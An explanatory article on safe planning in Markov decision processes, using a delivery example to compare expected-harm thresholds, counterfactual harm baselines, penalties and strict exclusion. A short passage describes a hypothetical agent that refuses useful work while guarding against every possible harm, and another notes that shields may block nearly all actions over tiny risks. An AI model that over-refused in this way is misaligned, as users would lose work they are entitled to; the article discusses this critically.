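# Safe planning in Markov decision processes with expected-harm constraints

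## Planning under uncertainty, end states and a worked example

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a series of choices whose results depend partly on chance, such as restocking a shop or steering a robot. In the standard version, a planner looks for the course of action with the highest expected reward. Safe planning adds a limit on expected harm. In its simplest form, the planner first discards every course of action whose expected harm exceeds the limit, then chooses the one with the highest expected reward from the rest.

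This concern goes back at least to *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011), a survey that first appeared in 1999. Its example is an office robot that fetches coffee, collects mail and tidies a lab. When the robot tries to move to the next room, it might succeed 90% of the time and stay where it was the other 10%. The survey mentions several standards for judging such a robot. It might have to reach its goal for certain, score well on average, or reach the goal with sufficient probability "while avoiding 'disastrous' states with near certainty". An expected-harm constraint is one way to express the requirement to avoid disastrous states in a form a planner can compute.

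### The parts of the model

A **state** is a description of the situation at one moment. It must include everything that affects what can happen next, so that knowing the past as well would not improve predictions. This requirement is the Markov assumption, which gives the model its name. Whether it holds depends on what the modeller includes in the state. If a vehicle's brakes fade after a long descent, for example, the modeller can restore the assumption by adding brake temperature to the state. Such additions make the model larger, and Boutilier and colleagues warn that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of features used to describe them.

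An **action** is something the agent can do in a state. The **transition probability** P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. For each state and action, these probabilities add up to one. *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes* (Puterman and Chan, 2022) points out that several random events may occur between two decisions, and the transition probability represents only the net change. A 2% chance of an accident on a road therefore includes accidents caused by the agent's mistakes, other people's mistakes and the weather.

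An **end state** is a state in which the agent takes no further action. If the process has a **finite horizon**, meaning a fixed number of decisions, the state after the last decision is an end state. In other models, an end state is one the agent cannot leave, such as a wreck. The same treatment covers both cases here, provided that every plan stops after a limited number of steps.

A **reward** is a number that measures how good a result is for the planner's purpose. Rewards can come at every step, but it is simpler to give them only at the end, so each end state e has a reward R(e). Because the end state is uncertain, the planner compares plans by expected reward, the average of R(e) weighted by the probability of each end state. Puterman and Chan call such a decision maker risk neutral. It is indifferent between a certain $100 and an even chance of $200 or nothing. They add that most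 of the literature on MDPs assumes risk neutrality, and that a policy that is optimal under one attitude to risk may not be optimal under another.

A **policy** is a rule that says which action to take. In general, it can depend on the whole history so far and can choose actions at random. Puterman and Chan note that a planner maximising expected reward over a finite horizon always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and the number of steps taken, and that never randomises. This result applies to reward maximisation without further conditions. Using a policy also requires the agent to know which state it is in, which is not guaranteed in partially observable models.

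### Backward induction

Even small problems have too many policies to find the best one by computing the expected reward of each. With ten states, three actions and five decisions, there are 3⁵⁰ ways to assign an action to every state at every step, or about 7 × 10²³. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, described this exhaustive search as the classical approach and judged it virtually impossible once chance plays a part.

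Bellman avoided this problem by observing that an agent needs to know only what to do now, given its current state, not its whole future course. Under his principle of optimality, whatever the first decision was and wherever it led, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal from that point on. A planner can therefore use **backward induction**, which solves the end of the problem first and uses that solution to work out earlier decisions.

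Write V(s) for the value of a state, the highest expected reward that any policy can achieve from there. Two rules fix it everywhere:

- For an end state e, V(e) = R(e).
- For any other state s, V(s) = the maximum over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), where the sum runs over all possible next states s′.

The planner begins with the states whose actions all lead straight to end states. For each of these states, it computes the expected reward of every action and records the largest value and the action that gave it. It then moves one step back, where the values of all possible next states are already known, and repeats this until it reaches the start. The recorded actions form an optimal policy. If actions have their own rewards or penalties, the planner adds them inside the sum. With ten states, three actions and five decisions, the procedure takes 150 expected-reward calculations.

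*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) states that backward induction yields a policy that is optimal from every state and at every time, and that every such policy satisfies the backward relation. If an agent's policy is optimal in this sense, its choices are therefore consistent with backward induction, even if the agent found the policy by trial and error or a different calculation. So the result of backward induction in an example is a fair guide to what any competent reward maximiser would do there.

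### The method in outline

The safe version of planning excludes some states and actions before running the same backward induction. For every end state e, the planner computes h(e), the expected harm that follows from finishing there, and excludes e if h(e) is above a fixed threshold τ. It then works backwards, forbidding any action that has any chance of leading to an excluded state. A state in which every action is forbidden is itself excluded, which may rule out further actions one step earlier. When there is nothing more to exclude, the planner runs backward induction on the remaining states and actions. If the start state is still included, the result is the policy with the highest expected reward among all policies that have no chance of reaching an excluded end state.

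Both halves of the procedure have precedents. In *Strong Probabilistic Planning*, Pereira, Barros and Cozman combine them for a planner that must always reach a goal. They remove actions that could lead to a dead end or a cycle, and prove that backward induction then finds the policy with the best average performance among those with the best worst case. In *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, Schmalz and Jain (2026) study only the exclusion half. Their models list the possible outcomes of each action without probabilities, and one of their algorithms spreads the label "unsafe" backwards from a given set of fail states.

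The filter can also work with an agent whose policy nobody fully understands. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, similarly remove actions that fail a safety test and let an arbitrary policy choose among the rest. Their test differs in that it requires a minimum level of social welfare to remain achievable after the action.

Planners often restrict the actions available in a state by attaching preconditions, which saves them from considering actions that would have no effect there. Boutilier and colleagues regard such restrictions as often a computational convenience, since a model could instead let the agent attempt any action and record the disastrous results in the transition probabilities. With a harm threshold, the restriction is no longer optional, because a forbidden action may be the one that a reward maximiser would pick.

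### The delivery example

A small example shows how this happens. An agent has to deliver a load that can spill, and it first chooses between the main road and a shortcut. The main road is dependable but long, so the delivery always arrives late. On the shortcut, the agent then chooses whether to drive fast or slowly. If it drives fast, it has a 98% chance of arriving early and a 2% chance of spilling the load. If it drives slowly, it has a 99% chance of arriving on time and a 1% chance of spilling the load.

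There are four end states, and the harm threshold is τ = 1.

| End state | Reward R(e) | Expected harm h(e) |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 14 | 0.2 |
| On time | 10 | 0.2 |
| Late | 6 | 0.1 |
| Spill | 0 | 50 |

Reward and harm are measured on separate scales, and the table gives no conversion between them. Even an uneventful delivery has a little expected harm, as any journey does. Only the spill exceeds the threshold, by a factor of fifty.

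Two choices of road and two of speed give four deterministic policies. Two of these never take the shortcut and differ only in what the agent would do there, so there are three distinct plans. Each plan's expected reward and expected harm are probability-weighted averages over the end states it can reach.

| Plan | Expected reward | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Main road | 6 | 0.1 |
| Slow shortcut | 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 9.9 | 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 50 = 0.698 |
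| Fast shortcut | 0.98 × 14 + 0.02 × 0 = 13.72 | 0.98 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 50 = 1.196 |

Most of the expected harm on the shortcut comes from the small chance of a spill. In the fast plan, the 2% chance of a spill contributes 1 of the 1.196 units, and in the slow plan, the 1% chance contributes 0.5 of the 0.698 units.

A planner without any constraint solves the problem by backward induction. It starts at the shortcut, the last place where the agent has a choice. Driving fast there is worth 13.72 and driving slowly 9.9, so the planner records 13.72 as the shortcut's value and driving fast as the action. One step back, at the start, the main road is worth 6 and the shortcut 13.72, so the plan is to take the shortcut and drive fast.

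The calculation is correct, but it does not use the column of expected harms. It counts a spill as a delivery that earns nothing, so a 2% chance of earning nothing instead of 14 lowers the value of the fast plan by 0.28. That is small compared with the fast plan's gain of nearly four units over the slow plan.

Planners of this kind take much larger risks in published examples. In one by Pereira and colleagues, an agent can take an action that has a 90% chance of reaching the goal in one step and a 10% chance of leading to a dead end. It can also take a slower route that is certain to reach the goal. Rewards shrink by a tenth with every step, so the risky action is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while the best plan that is certain to reach the goal within a bounded number of steps is worth 0.789. The standard algorithm therefore chooses the risky action. Pereira and colleagues accept that this may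 be advantageous in some applications, but object that failure is unacceptable in many others.

In 1954 Bellman described a similar case, in which each use of a gold-mining machine might damage it beyond repair. The machine can work in either of two mines, and the aim is to maximise the expected amount of gold it digs before it breaks. The best rule is to pick the mine with the higher ratio of immediate expected gain to immediate expected loss. Ruin affects this choice only through the gold that a broken machine can no longer dig. That may be the whole loss when a machine breaks, but the same approach to a spilled load would leave out any harm to the people and land nearby.

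If a designer tries to repair the delivery planner by giving the spill a negative reward, the planner keeps driving fast until the penalty reaches 382, more than 27 times the reward for the best possible delivery. It drives slowly when the penalty is between 382 and 390, and takes the main road above 390. To get a particular behaviour, the designer must therefore know fairly precisely how bad a spill is relative to the delivery reward, and changing the reward for early deliveries would shift these figures. A threshold on harm doesn't require this comparison, though somebody still has to choose τ and estimate h(e).

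## Expected harm and the threshold that makes an end state unsafe

The delivery example gave each end state one number for its expected harm, which has to include the harm from everything that might happen after the plan ends. Suppose a spilled load stays on the road nine times in ten, causing harm of 5, and runs into a stream one time in ten, causing harm of 455. The expected harm of a spill is then 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 455 = 50.

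In general, let H be the total harm, an uncertain quantity that is never negative. The expected harm of an end state e is

h(e) = E[H | e] = Σ x · P(H = x | e),

where the sum runs over every possible amount of harm x. The end state is **unsafe** if h(e) > τ, so one whose expected harm is exactly τ still passes. Because H can't fall below zero, a likely benefit can't cancel an unlikely injury. Benefits count only towards the reward.

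### Other ways to measure risk

A designer could test end states with a measure other than expected harm. One option is the probability that any harm occurs. Another is the worst case, the largest harm with a nonzero probability. A third is **conditional value at risk** (CVaR), the average harm over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst 5%. These measures give different results for the following two end states.

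| Measure | 1% chance of harm 200, otherwise none | Certain harm of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 2 | 2 |
| Probability of any harm | 1% | 100% |
| Worst case | 200 | 2 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 40 | 2 |

The CVaR of 40 arises because the worst 5% of outcomes consist of the 1% with harm 200 and another 4% with no harm.

With τ = 1, both end states are unsafe, and expected harm gives no reason to prefer either. Someone who considers the rare disaster much worse can use CVaR or assign disasters a larger harm. The probability of any harm ranks the rare disaster as the safer of the two, because it ignores the size of the harm. A threshold on worst-case harm would rule out almost every car journey, since a fatal crash is always possible, however unlikely.

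Expected harm also suits backward induction, because a planner can compute a plan's expected harm by averaging the expected harms of its end states, weighted by their probabilities. Averaging the end states' CVaRs doesn't generally give the plan's CVaR. For example, if a plan is equally likely to end in a certain harm of 2 or in no harm, its expected harm is 1, but its CVaR is 2 because the worst 5% of outcomes all have harm 2.

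Whether an end state passes the test depends on how finely the modeller divides the end states. With τ = 3, an end state with a 1% chance of harm 200 has an expected harm of 2 and passes. If the modeller splits it into "disaster" and "no disaster", the disaster state has an expected harm of 200 and fails, and strict exclusion then forbids every action that might lead to it. The two models describe the same world and differ only in whether the chance event falls before or after the end of the plan. A modeller who wants to rule out disasters therefore has to give them separate end states.

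### The baseline for harm

A harm of 50 means that somebody is worse off by 50 relative to some baseline, which has to be specified. In an early paper, *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) used the state of the world when the agent received its instructions. Under their "dont-disturb" constraint, any protected condition that held at the start must still hold after every action. For example, if a user protects all files that have no backup on tape and then asks a software agent to free disk space, the agent must back up a file before deleting it, find another way to free space, or refuse. It doesn't have to repair violations that existed before it began.

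Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent was the only cause of change. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) found in experiments that, without this assumption, using the starting state as the baseline can make an agent interfere with changes it did not cause. Comparing outcomes with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing avoids this problem but can cause "offsetting". For example, an agent might rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without the agent.

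Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, let the designer choose the comparison, which they call the default action. It might be no treatment when judging a medicine, or standard clinical practice when judging a doctor. Suppose that an agent takes action a in context x, and outcome y follows. The harm it caused, compared with the default action ā, is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)}.

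Here U is the affected person's utility, and Y_ā is the outcome the default action would have produced. To calculate the harm, one first infers the background conditions, such as the patient's constitution, from what actually happened. One then works out what the default action would have led to under those same conditions. The harm is the utility the person lost compared with that outcome, or zero if they lost none.

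The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments leave 80% alive, so they are equal on any measure based only on survival rates. But everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died anyway, so its expected harm is 0. Half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have survived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1 lives per patient.

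This definition can still give a value for h(e) if the end state records what the agent did. "Dead after treatment 1" has an expected harm of 0, and "dead after treatment 2" has an expected harm of 0.5. A model with a single "dead" end state could not represent this difference.

Richens and colleagues build this measure into an objective, U − λh, where λ is the agent's aversion to harm. They prove that for any positive λ, an agent with this objective never picks a needlessly harmful action, meaning one for which some alternative has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. They also prove that no "factual" objective, one that depends only on the context, the action and the actual outcome, has this guarantee. As long as outcomes matter enough to the person, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make the objective favour a needlessly harmful action, even if the agent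 retrains.

In one illustration, an AI assistant manages an $80 investment for a user called Alice. It can scale the investment up or down, cancel it, or make a clever trade that is certain to add $10 to her return. An assistant that penalises variance never chooses the clever trade, and may cancel the investment to escape market swings that it did not cause. A harm-averse assistant never lowers her expected return. In a dosing model for the drug aripiprazole, doses slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%.

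The proof about factual objectives shows that a damaging change exists, but not that it is likely. It also uses the counterfactual definition of harm, so it is less convincing to someone who thinks a death is equally bad whatever caused it.

In *Do No Harm*, Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024) turn counterfactual harm into a constraint for reinforcement learning, using a whole default policy, such as braking, as the baseline. The constraint is meant to avoid penalising an agent for accidents that no policy could have prevented, because the usual training method would then keep raising the penalty indefinitely. At each state the agent visits, they replay events under the default policy, with the same road friction and other disturbances where these are known. They count only how much more severely the agent breaks the safety limit than the default policy would have, and require this excess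 to be zero in expectation.

They also considered weaker versions of the harm constraint. Requiring the agent to be no worse than the default on average over all starting points would let it cause accidents in some places and make up for them in others. They note that CVaR would not solve this, because it also averages across the worst outcomes. In simulations of a rover on a track with uncertain friction and of a tractor-trailer parking, the harm constraint produced safer policies than existing constrained methods.

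*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) defines an action as harming a person if the outcome is strictly worse than the same person would have had under a reference action. The harm rate is the probability of harm, and the harm value is the expected size of the loss. The method subtracts β times the harm rate from the outcome, where β sets the weight on safety. In the paper's example, four patients each face a choice of surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery both times gives a total outcome of 30 and a harm rate of one half. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and a harm rate of one quarter.

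*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default level of utility instead of a default action. Roughly, an event harms someone if it causes their utility to fall below that level. People may disagree about the right level, and Beckers and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it makes clear what the disagreement is about. Vaskov and colleagues preferred a default policy for moving systems, where setting a sensible utility level would itself require analysing what the system can do.

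### The case against counterfactual baselines

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, argue that counterfactual harm can lead to absurd choices. A player must use either the status quo gun, which kills with probability 1/6, or a safer gun, which kills with probability 1/7, and the two outcomes are independent. Switching to the safer gun "saves" the player with probability 6/42, when only the old gun would have fired, and "kills" the player with probability 5/42, when only the new one fires. If causing a death counts twice as much as preventing one, switching scores 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so a player who follows this rule keeps the more dangerous gun.

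A threshold on end states can give the same result. With the old gun as the default, "dead from the old gun" has zero harm, while "dead from the new gun" has an expected harm of 5/6 of a life, because the old gun would have spared the player with probability 5/6. If τ is half a life, only death from the new gun counts as unsafe. Strict exclusion then rules out the new gun, although it is safer, and leaves the planner with the old one.

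Gelman and Mikhaeil propose averaging over the spin of each gun before comparing them. Switching then causes no harm, because it raises the survival probability from 5/6 to 6/7. They accept that the answer may differ for two snakebite antidotes with the same death rates, each of which fails in people with a particular genetic condition, because switching kills particular people whom the old antidote would have saved. This suggests that replaying events under another policy makes sense when both policies face the same conditions. Vaskov and colleagues have good reason to hold an icy road fixed, since it is equally icy whichever policy the car follows, but two separate spins have nothing in common to hold fixed.

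*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) defends the original rule. It applies the roulette numbers to a judge choosing between release and cash bail, where bail prevents a rearrest in 6/42 of cases and causes a rearrest in 5/42. A judge who gives extra weight to harm done by the state might reasonably choose release. The paper proves that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice when the things being ranked include both what actually happened and what each option would have led to. It also shows that averaging first, as Gelman and Mikhaeil propose, can violate one of those axioms. These results answer the charge that the original rule is incoherent, but it could still be a bad rule for roulette.

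A related objection is that counterfactual comparisons can form a cycle. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) construct an example with three options for tuberculosis. When the options are compared in pairs by how many patients do worse, strong antibiotics are at least as good as giving no treatment, and weak antibiotics are at least as good as strong ones, yet giving no treatment is better than giving weak antibiotics. Part of the problem is that the count weights avoiding death and avoiding mild side effects equally. Koch and colleagues reply that the cycle disappears if the decision maker evaluates all three options together. A planner that scores every option against one fixed default also avoids the cycle, because each option then has a single score.

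The most serious practical difficulty is that nobody can observe both what happened and what would have happened. Koch and Imai (2025) prove in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* that even good data on treatments and outcomes determine the expected counterfactual loss only if the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each possible action's outcome. With only two actions, any such loss ranks policies the same way as some ordinary loss based on actual outcomes. Harm as Richens and colleagues define it generally doesn't have this form. In their example, trials of the two treatments would produce identical results, compatible with any harm from 0 to 0.2 lives per patient. The harm values of 0 and 0.1 come from assumptions about how each treatment works.

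Li and colleagues face the same problem and assume a value for the correlation between a person's outcomes under the two actions. For example, if outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 under both actions, and the new action is better by 0.5 on average, their formula gives a harm rate of 36% when the correlation is zero and 13% when it is 0.9. The correlation can't be determined from any data, so they recommend trying a range of values. *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (2022) instead calculates bounds on the expected utility and chooses the policy whose largest possible loss is smallest.

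Some uses of the concept of harm don't need counterfactuals. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) prove in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* that, in the two-treatment settings they study, one can detect counterfactual harm from data exactly when one can also detect a group that does worse on average with treatment. For a planner, this favours using the expected harm of the actual outcome, which is simpler, unless it matters who or what caused the harm and a credible causal model can establish the cause.

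### A constraint or a penalty

Once the designer has a measure of harm, the planner can either limit it or subtract it from the reward. The delivery example shows how these differ. With a penalty of λ for each unit of expected harm, the three plans score as follows:

- Main road: 6 − 0.1λ
- Slow shortcut: 9.9 − 0.698λ
- Fast shortcut: 13.72 − 1.196λ

When λ is small, the fast shortcut is optimal. It ties with the main road at λ = 7.72 / 1.096, or about 7.04, and above that the main road is optimal. The slow shortcut is better than the main road only if λ is below about 6.52, and better than the fast shortcut only if λ is above about 7.67. No λ satisfies both conditions, so the slow shortcut is never optimal.

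The slow shortcut earns slightly too little reward for any penalty on expected harm to select it. A random mixture of the other two plans with the same expected harm of 0.698 would earn about 10.2, against 9.9 for the slow shortcut, and a penalty can only select plans that no such mixture beats. When only spills were penalized, driving slowly was best for a narrow range of penalties. Also penalizing the shortcut's small everyday harms eliminates that range.

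If the planner had to commit to one of the three plans, it would choose the slow shortcut under a limit of 1 on the whole plan's expected harm. The threshold on end states is stricter, because it excludes the spill and therefore both ways of driving the shortcut. The usual training method for constraints, which Vaskov and colleagues also use, automatically raises a penalty until the agent meets the limit. Here, the agent would switch from the fast shortcut, which breaks the limit, directly to the main road, skipping the slow shortcut.

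With a penalty, a large enough reward can also outweigh any amount of harm. If the reward for arriving early doubled to 28, the fast shortcut would remain the best plan until λ reached about 19.6. Doubling the reward does not change which end states exceed τ. On the other hand, a penalty never rules out every plan, and it avoids the sudden jump at the threshold, where an expected harm of 0.99 is allowed without penalty and 1.01 is forbidden.

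Weld and Etzioni chose constraints mainly for computational reasons. An agent that maximises utility may have to examine every plan to find the best, while theirs could stop at the first plan that reached the goal and met the constraints. They accepted that constraints can express less than utilities, and left open how to handle trade-offs without heavy computation. They also assumed that every action had a predictable result. A threshold on expected harm extends the idea to uncertain results, but requires probabilities and a scale of harm.

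### Harm before the end, after it and from doing nothing

An end state describes how things stand when the plan finishes, so it may leave out harm done on the way. If the delivery vehicle hits a cyclist and still arrives on time, "on time" with an expected harm of 0.2 misdescribes the outcome. The modeller can record the harm by splitting the end state into "on time, nobody hurt" and "on time, cyclist hurt", or by adding a running total of harm to every state.

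Recording the harm also prevents a later repair from erasing it. Weld and Etzioni's weaker constraint, "restore", requires a condition to hold only when the plan finishes. That is enough for an agent that decompresses files to search them and compresses them again afterwards, but it would not account for the cyclist's pain if the injury healed before the delivery was complete.

In principle, h(e) already includes harm that occurs after the end state is reached. If a spill contaminates a well ten years later, that harm counts toward the average. Researchers studying side effects have found delayed harm hard to handle when an agent compares its situation with a baseline at each step, because the damage may not have appeared yet. A common remedy is to simulate what would happen if the agent took no further action. *Low impact agency* (2023) points out that the simulation must run long enough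 to include the delayed effects.

Even then, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) shows that an agent may have no reason to undo a delayed effect that its task made necessary. An agent that has to open a door receives the same penalty whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Assessing harm at the end state avoids this problem, because "door left open" and "door closed" can have different values of h(e). The simulation's assumption that the agent takes no further action is also true at an end state. The designer still has to decide how far ahead to look and how to estimate what happens, and mistakes in those estimates weaken any guarantee.

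Doing nothing can also be harmful. If a vehicle carrying medicine never leaves the depot, a patient may die. The planner should therefore treat inaction like any other action, with its own end states and expected harms. Whether those harms count depends on the default action used for comparison. If the default is inaction, then by definition inaction can never cause harm. Richens and colleagues defend this result for someone who decides not to give a friend a set of golf clubs, but they would make handing over the clubs the default for a shop assistant whose customer has already paid, so withholding them counts as harm. Choosing the default therefore requires a judgement about what the agent owes to people.

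An example from Beckers and colleagues shows how much can depend on that judgement. A self-driving car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary car, too little time for its driver, Bob, to take over. The self-driving car steers into a safety fence, which injures Bob less badly than the collision would have. Measured against doing nothing, neither hitting the fence nor doing nothing causes harm, so a threshold on counterfactual harm would allow both. If the planner instead counts the injuries themselves, the harm in both end states may exceed τ, leaving no permitted action. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that inaction is not always a safe baseline.

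Making an agent responsible for all the harm it fails to prevent has its own drawbacks. Weld and Etzioni considered an agent that would stop people from harming themselves, and expected users to find it "extremely annoying". It might also refuse useful work and spend all its time checking for dangers.

### Choosing the threshold

τ expresses how much harm people are willing to accept, so no formula gives its right value. One approach is to compare with existing practice. Vaskov and colleagues in effect set the threshold to zero for harm beyond that of a default policy, so the choice of default determines how much harm is accepted. Another approach is to let the user choose τ. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) does this for systems that help experts make predictions, where harm means that the system leads an expert to do worse than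 they would have done alone. The user sets a limit on average harm, and the method looks for all the system settings that stay below it.

To set a threshold on end states, the designer can list them in order of expected harm and look for a gap between the ordinary ones and those that should never happen. The gap is wide in the delivery example. Any τ of at least 0.2 and below 50 excludes only the spill, so the designer doesn't need to know whether the right value is 1 or 10. A τ of at least 0.1 and below 0.2 also excludes arriving early or on time, leaving only late delivery by the main road, because the shortcut carries slightly more everyday harm. If τ is below 0.1, all four end states are unsafe and the planner has no permitted plan.

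## Working backwards: excluding every state that could lead to an unsafe end

Once the delivery vehicle is on the shortcut, the agent can no longer rule out a spill, so the planner must also forbid some earlier choices.

**Strict exclusion** finds these choices with an algorithm that keeps a set W of states it has not excluded:

1. Put every state into W except the unsafe end states, which are those with h(e) > τ.
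2. Forbid every action that could lead to a state outside W.
3. Remove from W every state that is not an end state and has no permitted action left.
4. If step 3 removed anything, go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The states that remain form the **safe region**, and the planner runs backward induction within it.

In the delivery example, only the spill is unsafe, so W starts with the other five states: the start, the shortcut, and early, on-time and late delivery. Step 2 forbids driving fast and driving slowly, because either could cause a spill. The shortcut now has no permitted action, so step 3 removes it. On the second pass, step 2 forbids turning onto the shortcut. The main road is still permitted, so the start stays in W and the algorithm stops. The only remaining plan is the main road, with a reward of 6 and an expected harm of 0.1.

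This safety means giving up a lot of reward, since the slow shortcut would earn 9.9. Strict exclusion depends only on whether a transition probability is zero, so it would reject the shortcut even if the chance of a spill fell from 1% to one in a billion, which would reduce the shortcut's expected harm from 0.698 to about 0.2.

### The safe region as a fixed point

For any set of states W, let F(W) contain:

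- every end state e with h(e) ≤ τ, and
- every other state with at least one action whose possible next states all lie in W.

A set W is a fixed point of F if F(W) = W. The safe region is the largest such set, called the **greatest fixed point**, and the algorithm finds it by applying F repeatedly until the set stops changing.

To see why the result is the largest, call a set X self-contained if each member is either an end state that passes the test or a state with an action that can lead only to members of X. W initially contains all of X. As long as it does, every non-end state in X has a permitted action, so step 3 can't remove it. The safe region therefore contains every self-contained set.

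Schmalz and Jain write the same rule as an equation. Let V(s) be 1 if s is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Unsafe end states have V = 1, other end states have V = 0, and for the remaining states

V(s) = min over actions a of max over possible next states s′ of V(s′).

Ordinary backward induction averages over the possible next states, while this equation takes the worst of them. The calculation is the same as for a game in which an opponent picks the outcome of each action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a delivery drone flying between buildings in a southwest wind. In one cell next to a building, the wind could blow the drone into the building whether it heads north or east, so the algorithm excludes that cell. It then repeatedly excludes any cell from which the wind could force the drone into an excluded one.

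A simple implementation re-examines every transition on every pass. With n states there may be n passes, so the running time grows with n times the number of transitions. A faster one keeps a list of newly excluded states. For each state on the list, it forbids the actions that could lead there and adds any state that has just lost its last permitted action. It examines each transition at most once, so the running time is linear in the number of transitions. If every plan has a limited number of steps and the state records the step, a single sweep from the last step to the first is enough.

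### Two guarantees

If an agent starts in the safe region, takes only permitted actions and is certain to finish, its expected harm is at most τ. This holds for any such policy, even one that is random, depends on the whole history, or is designed to cause as much harm as possible.

The proof is short. A permitted action can lead only to states in the safe region, so the agent never leaves it and must finish in an end state with h(e) ≤ τ. If policy π finishes in e with probability P_π(e), then

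E[H] = Σ P_π(e) · h(e) ≤ τ · Σ P_π(e) = τ.

A hostile policy can choose the weights in this average, but no choice of weights can raise an average above its largest term.

The proof assumes that h(e) is the same however the agent reached e. Suppose the end state "late" includes deliveries with the tailgate latched or unlatched, and h(e) = 0.1 is an average over ordinary drivers. A hostile agent could leave the tailgate unlatched every time, and its expected harm might be much higher. To restore the guarantee, the modeller can split the end state in two or use the higher harm for both kinds of delivery.

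The second guarantee is that strict exclusion never blocks a policy that is certain to avoid unsafe end states. For any such policy, let X be the set of states it might visit. X contains no unsafe end state, and from any state in X that isn't an end state, every action the policy might take leads only to states in X. X is therefore self-contained, so it lies inside the safe region and all of those actions are permitted.

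The planner therefore finds the highest expected reward available without any risk of an unsafe end. If the algorithm removes the start state, no risk-free policy exists. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) states the same two guarantees for a requirement that the agent never reach a bad state, and proves that no rule can provide both in general when some probability of failure is acceptable.

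*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) argues that removing unsafe states and actions is not enough to define safety in general. In its counter-example, a safe policy and an unsafe one both use the same action, because safety there depends on how often the agent visits a state. Strict exclusion avoids this difficulty because an action with no chance of leading to an unsafe end still has none however often the agent repeats it.

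### Plans that never finish

The first guarantee covers only plans that finish. Suppose the main road has a roundabout that the agent can circle forever. Doing so may burn fuel and block traffic, but the agent never reaches an end state, so the test never counts this harm. If a policy finishes with probability q, the proof shows only that the runs that finish contribute at most qτ to its expected harm.

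The loophole arises because a state whose only action leads back to itself reduces the equation for V to V(s) = V(s), which is true for both 0 and 1. The algorithm starts with the largest possible set and removes only the states it must, so it treats this state as safe.

One remedy is to add a step counter to the state and end every plan after a fixed number of steps, for example 100. "Still circling after 100 steps" is then an end state with its own expected harm. If that harm exceeds τ, strict exclusion works backwards from this end state and forces the agent to leave the roundabout before the limit. However, the counter multiplies the number of states by up to 100.

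Pereira and colleagues instead build their set of states outwards from the goal. They add a state only if it has an action whose possible outcomes are all already in the set. Each such action brings the agent closer to the goal, so the agent can't loop. This rule also excludes some useful actions. In their example, one action may leave the agent where it was, but an agent that keeps trying will almost surely reach the goal. Standard planning chooses this action, but their method excludes it because the number of attempts has no upper limit.

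### When no plan survives, and whether stopping is safe

The safe region may be empty or exclude the start. If the main road also had a one-in-a-million chance of a spill, its expected harm would still be only about 0.1, but strict exclusion would remove the start and leave no plan. Most real actions carry some risk of this size. Heck and colleagues warn that shields of this kind may block most actions because of tiny probabilities, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that a drone may be unable to rule out a collision with an aircraft that behaves very erratically.

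The outcome can therefore depend on whether the modeller includes a remote possibility. A modeller who leaves out the one-in-a-million spill gets a plan with a proof of safety, while a more careful one who includes it gets no plan. Rules that tolerate small risks avoid this problem but give up part of the guarantee.

The safe region can't be empty if every state has a "stop" action leading to an end state that passes the test, because no state then loses its last permitted action. For example, parking on the shortcut with the load secured might have an expected harm of 0.3. The shortcut would then stay in the safe region, although parking would be the only permitted action there. Stopping has to pass the same test as any other ending, and switching off a drone's motors in mid-air would fail it.

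The model also has to include stops that the agent doesn't choose. If an operator may halt the vehicle at any moment, every action needs "halted here" as a possible outcome. Strict exclusion will then keep the vehicle away from places where a halt would be unsafe, such as a level crossing. An agent may also get stuck in a state with no actions. Step 3 removes such a state unless the modeller has declared it an end state and estimated its harm.

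A system may still be outside the safe region, perhaps because it was switched on there. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends preparing a fallback for this case, such as braking, landing or taking the least dangerous action available.

### Dead ends

An excluded state is easy to confuse with a **dead end**, a term planning researchers also use. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, define a dead end as a state from which no policy has any chance of reaching the goal, whereas an excluded state is one from which no policy can rule out an unsafe end. With a safe return to the depot added, the delivery example has states that are dead ends only, excluded only, both, and neither.

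| State | Can the agent still deliver? | Can it rule out a spill? |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Yes | Yes |
| Shortcut | Yes | No |
| Back at the depot with the load | No | Yes |
| Spill | No | No |

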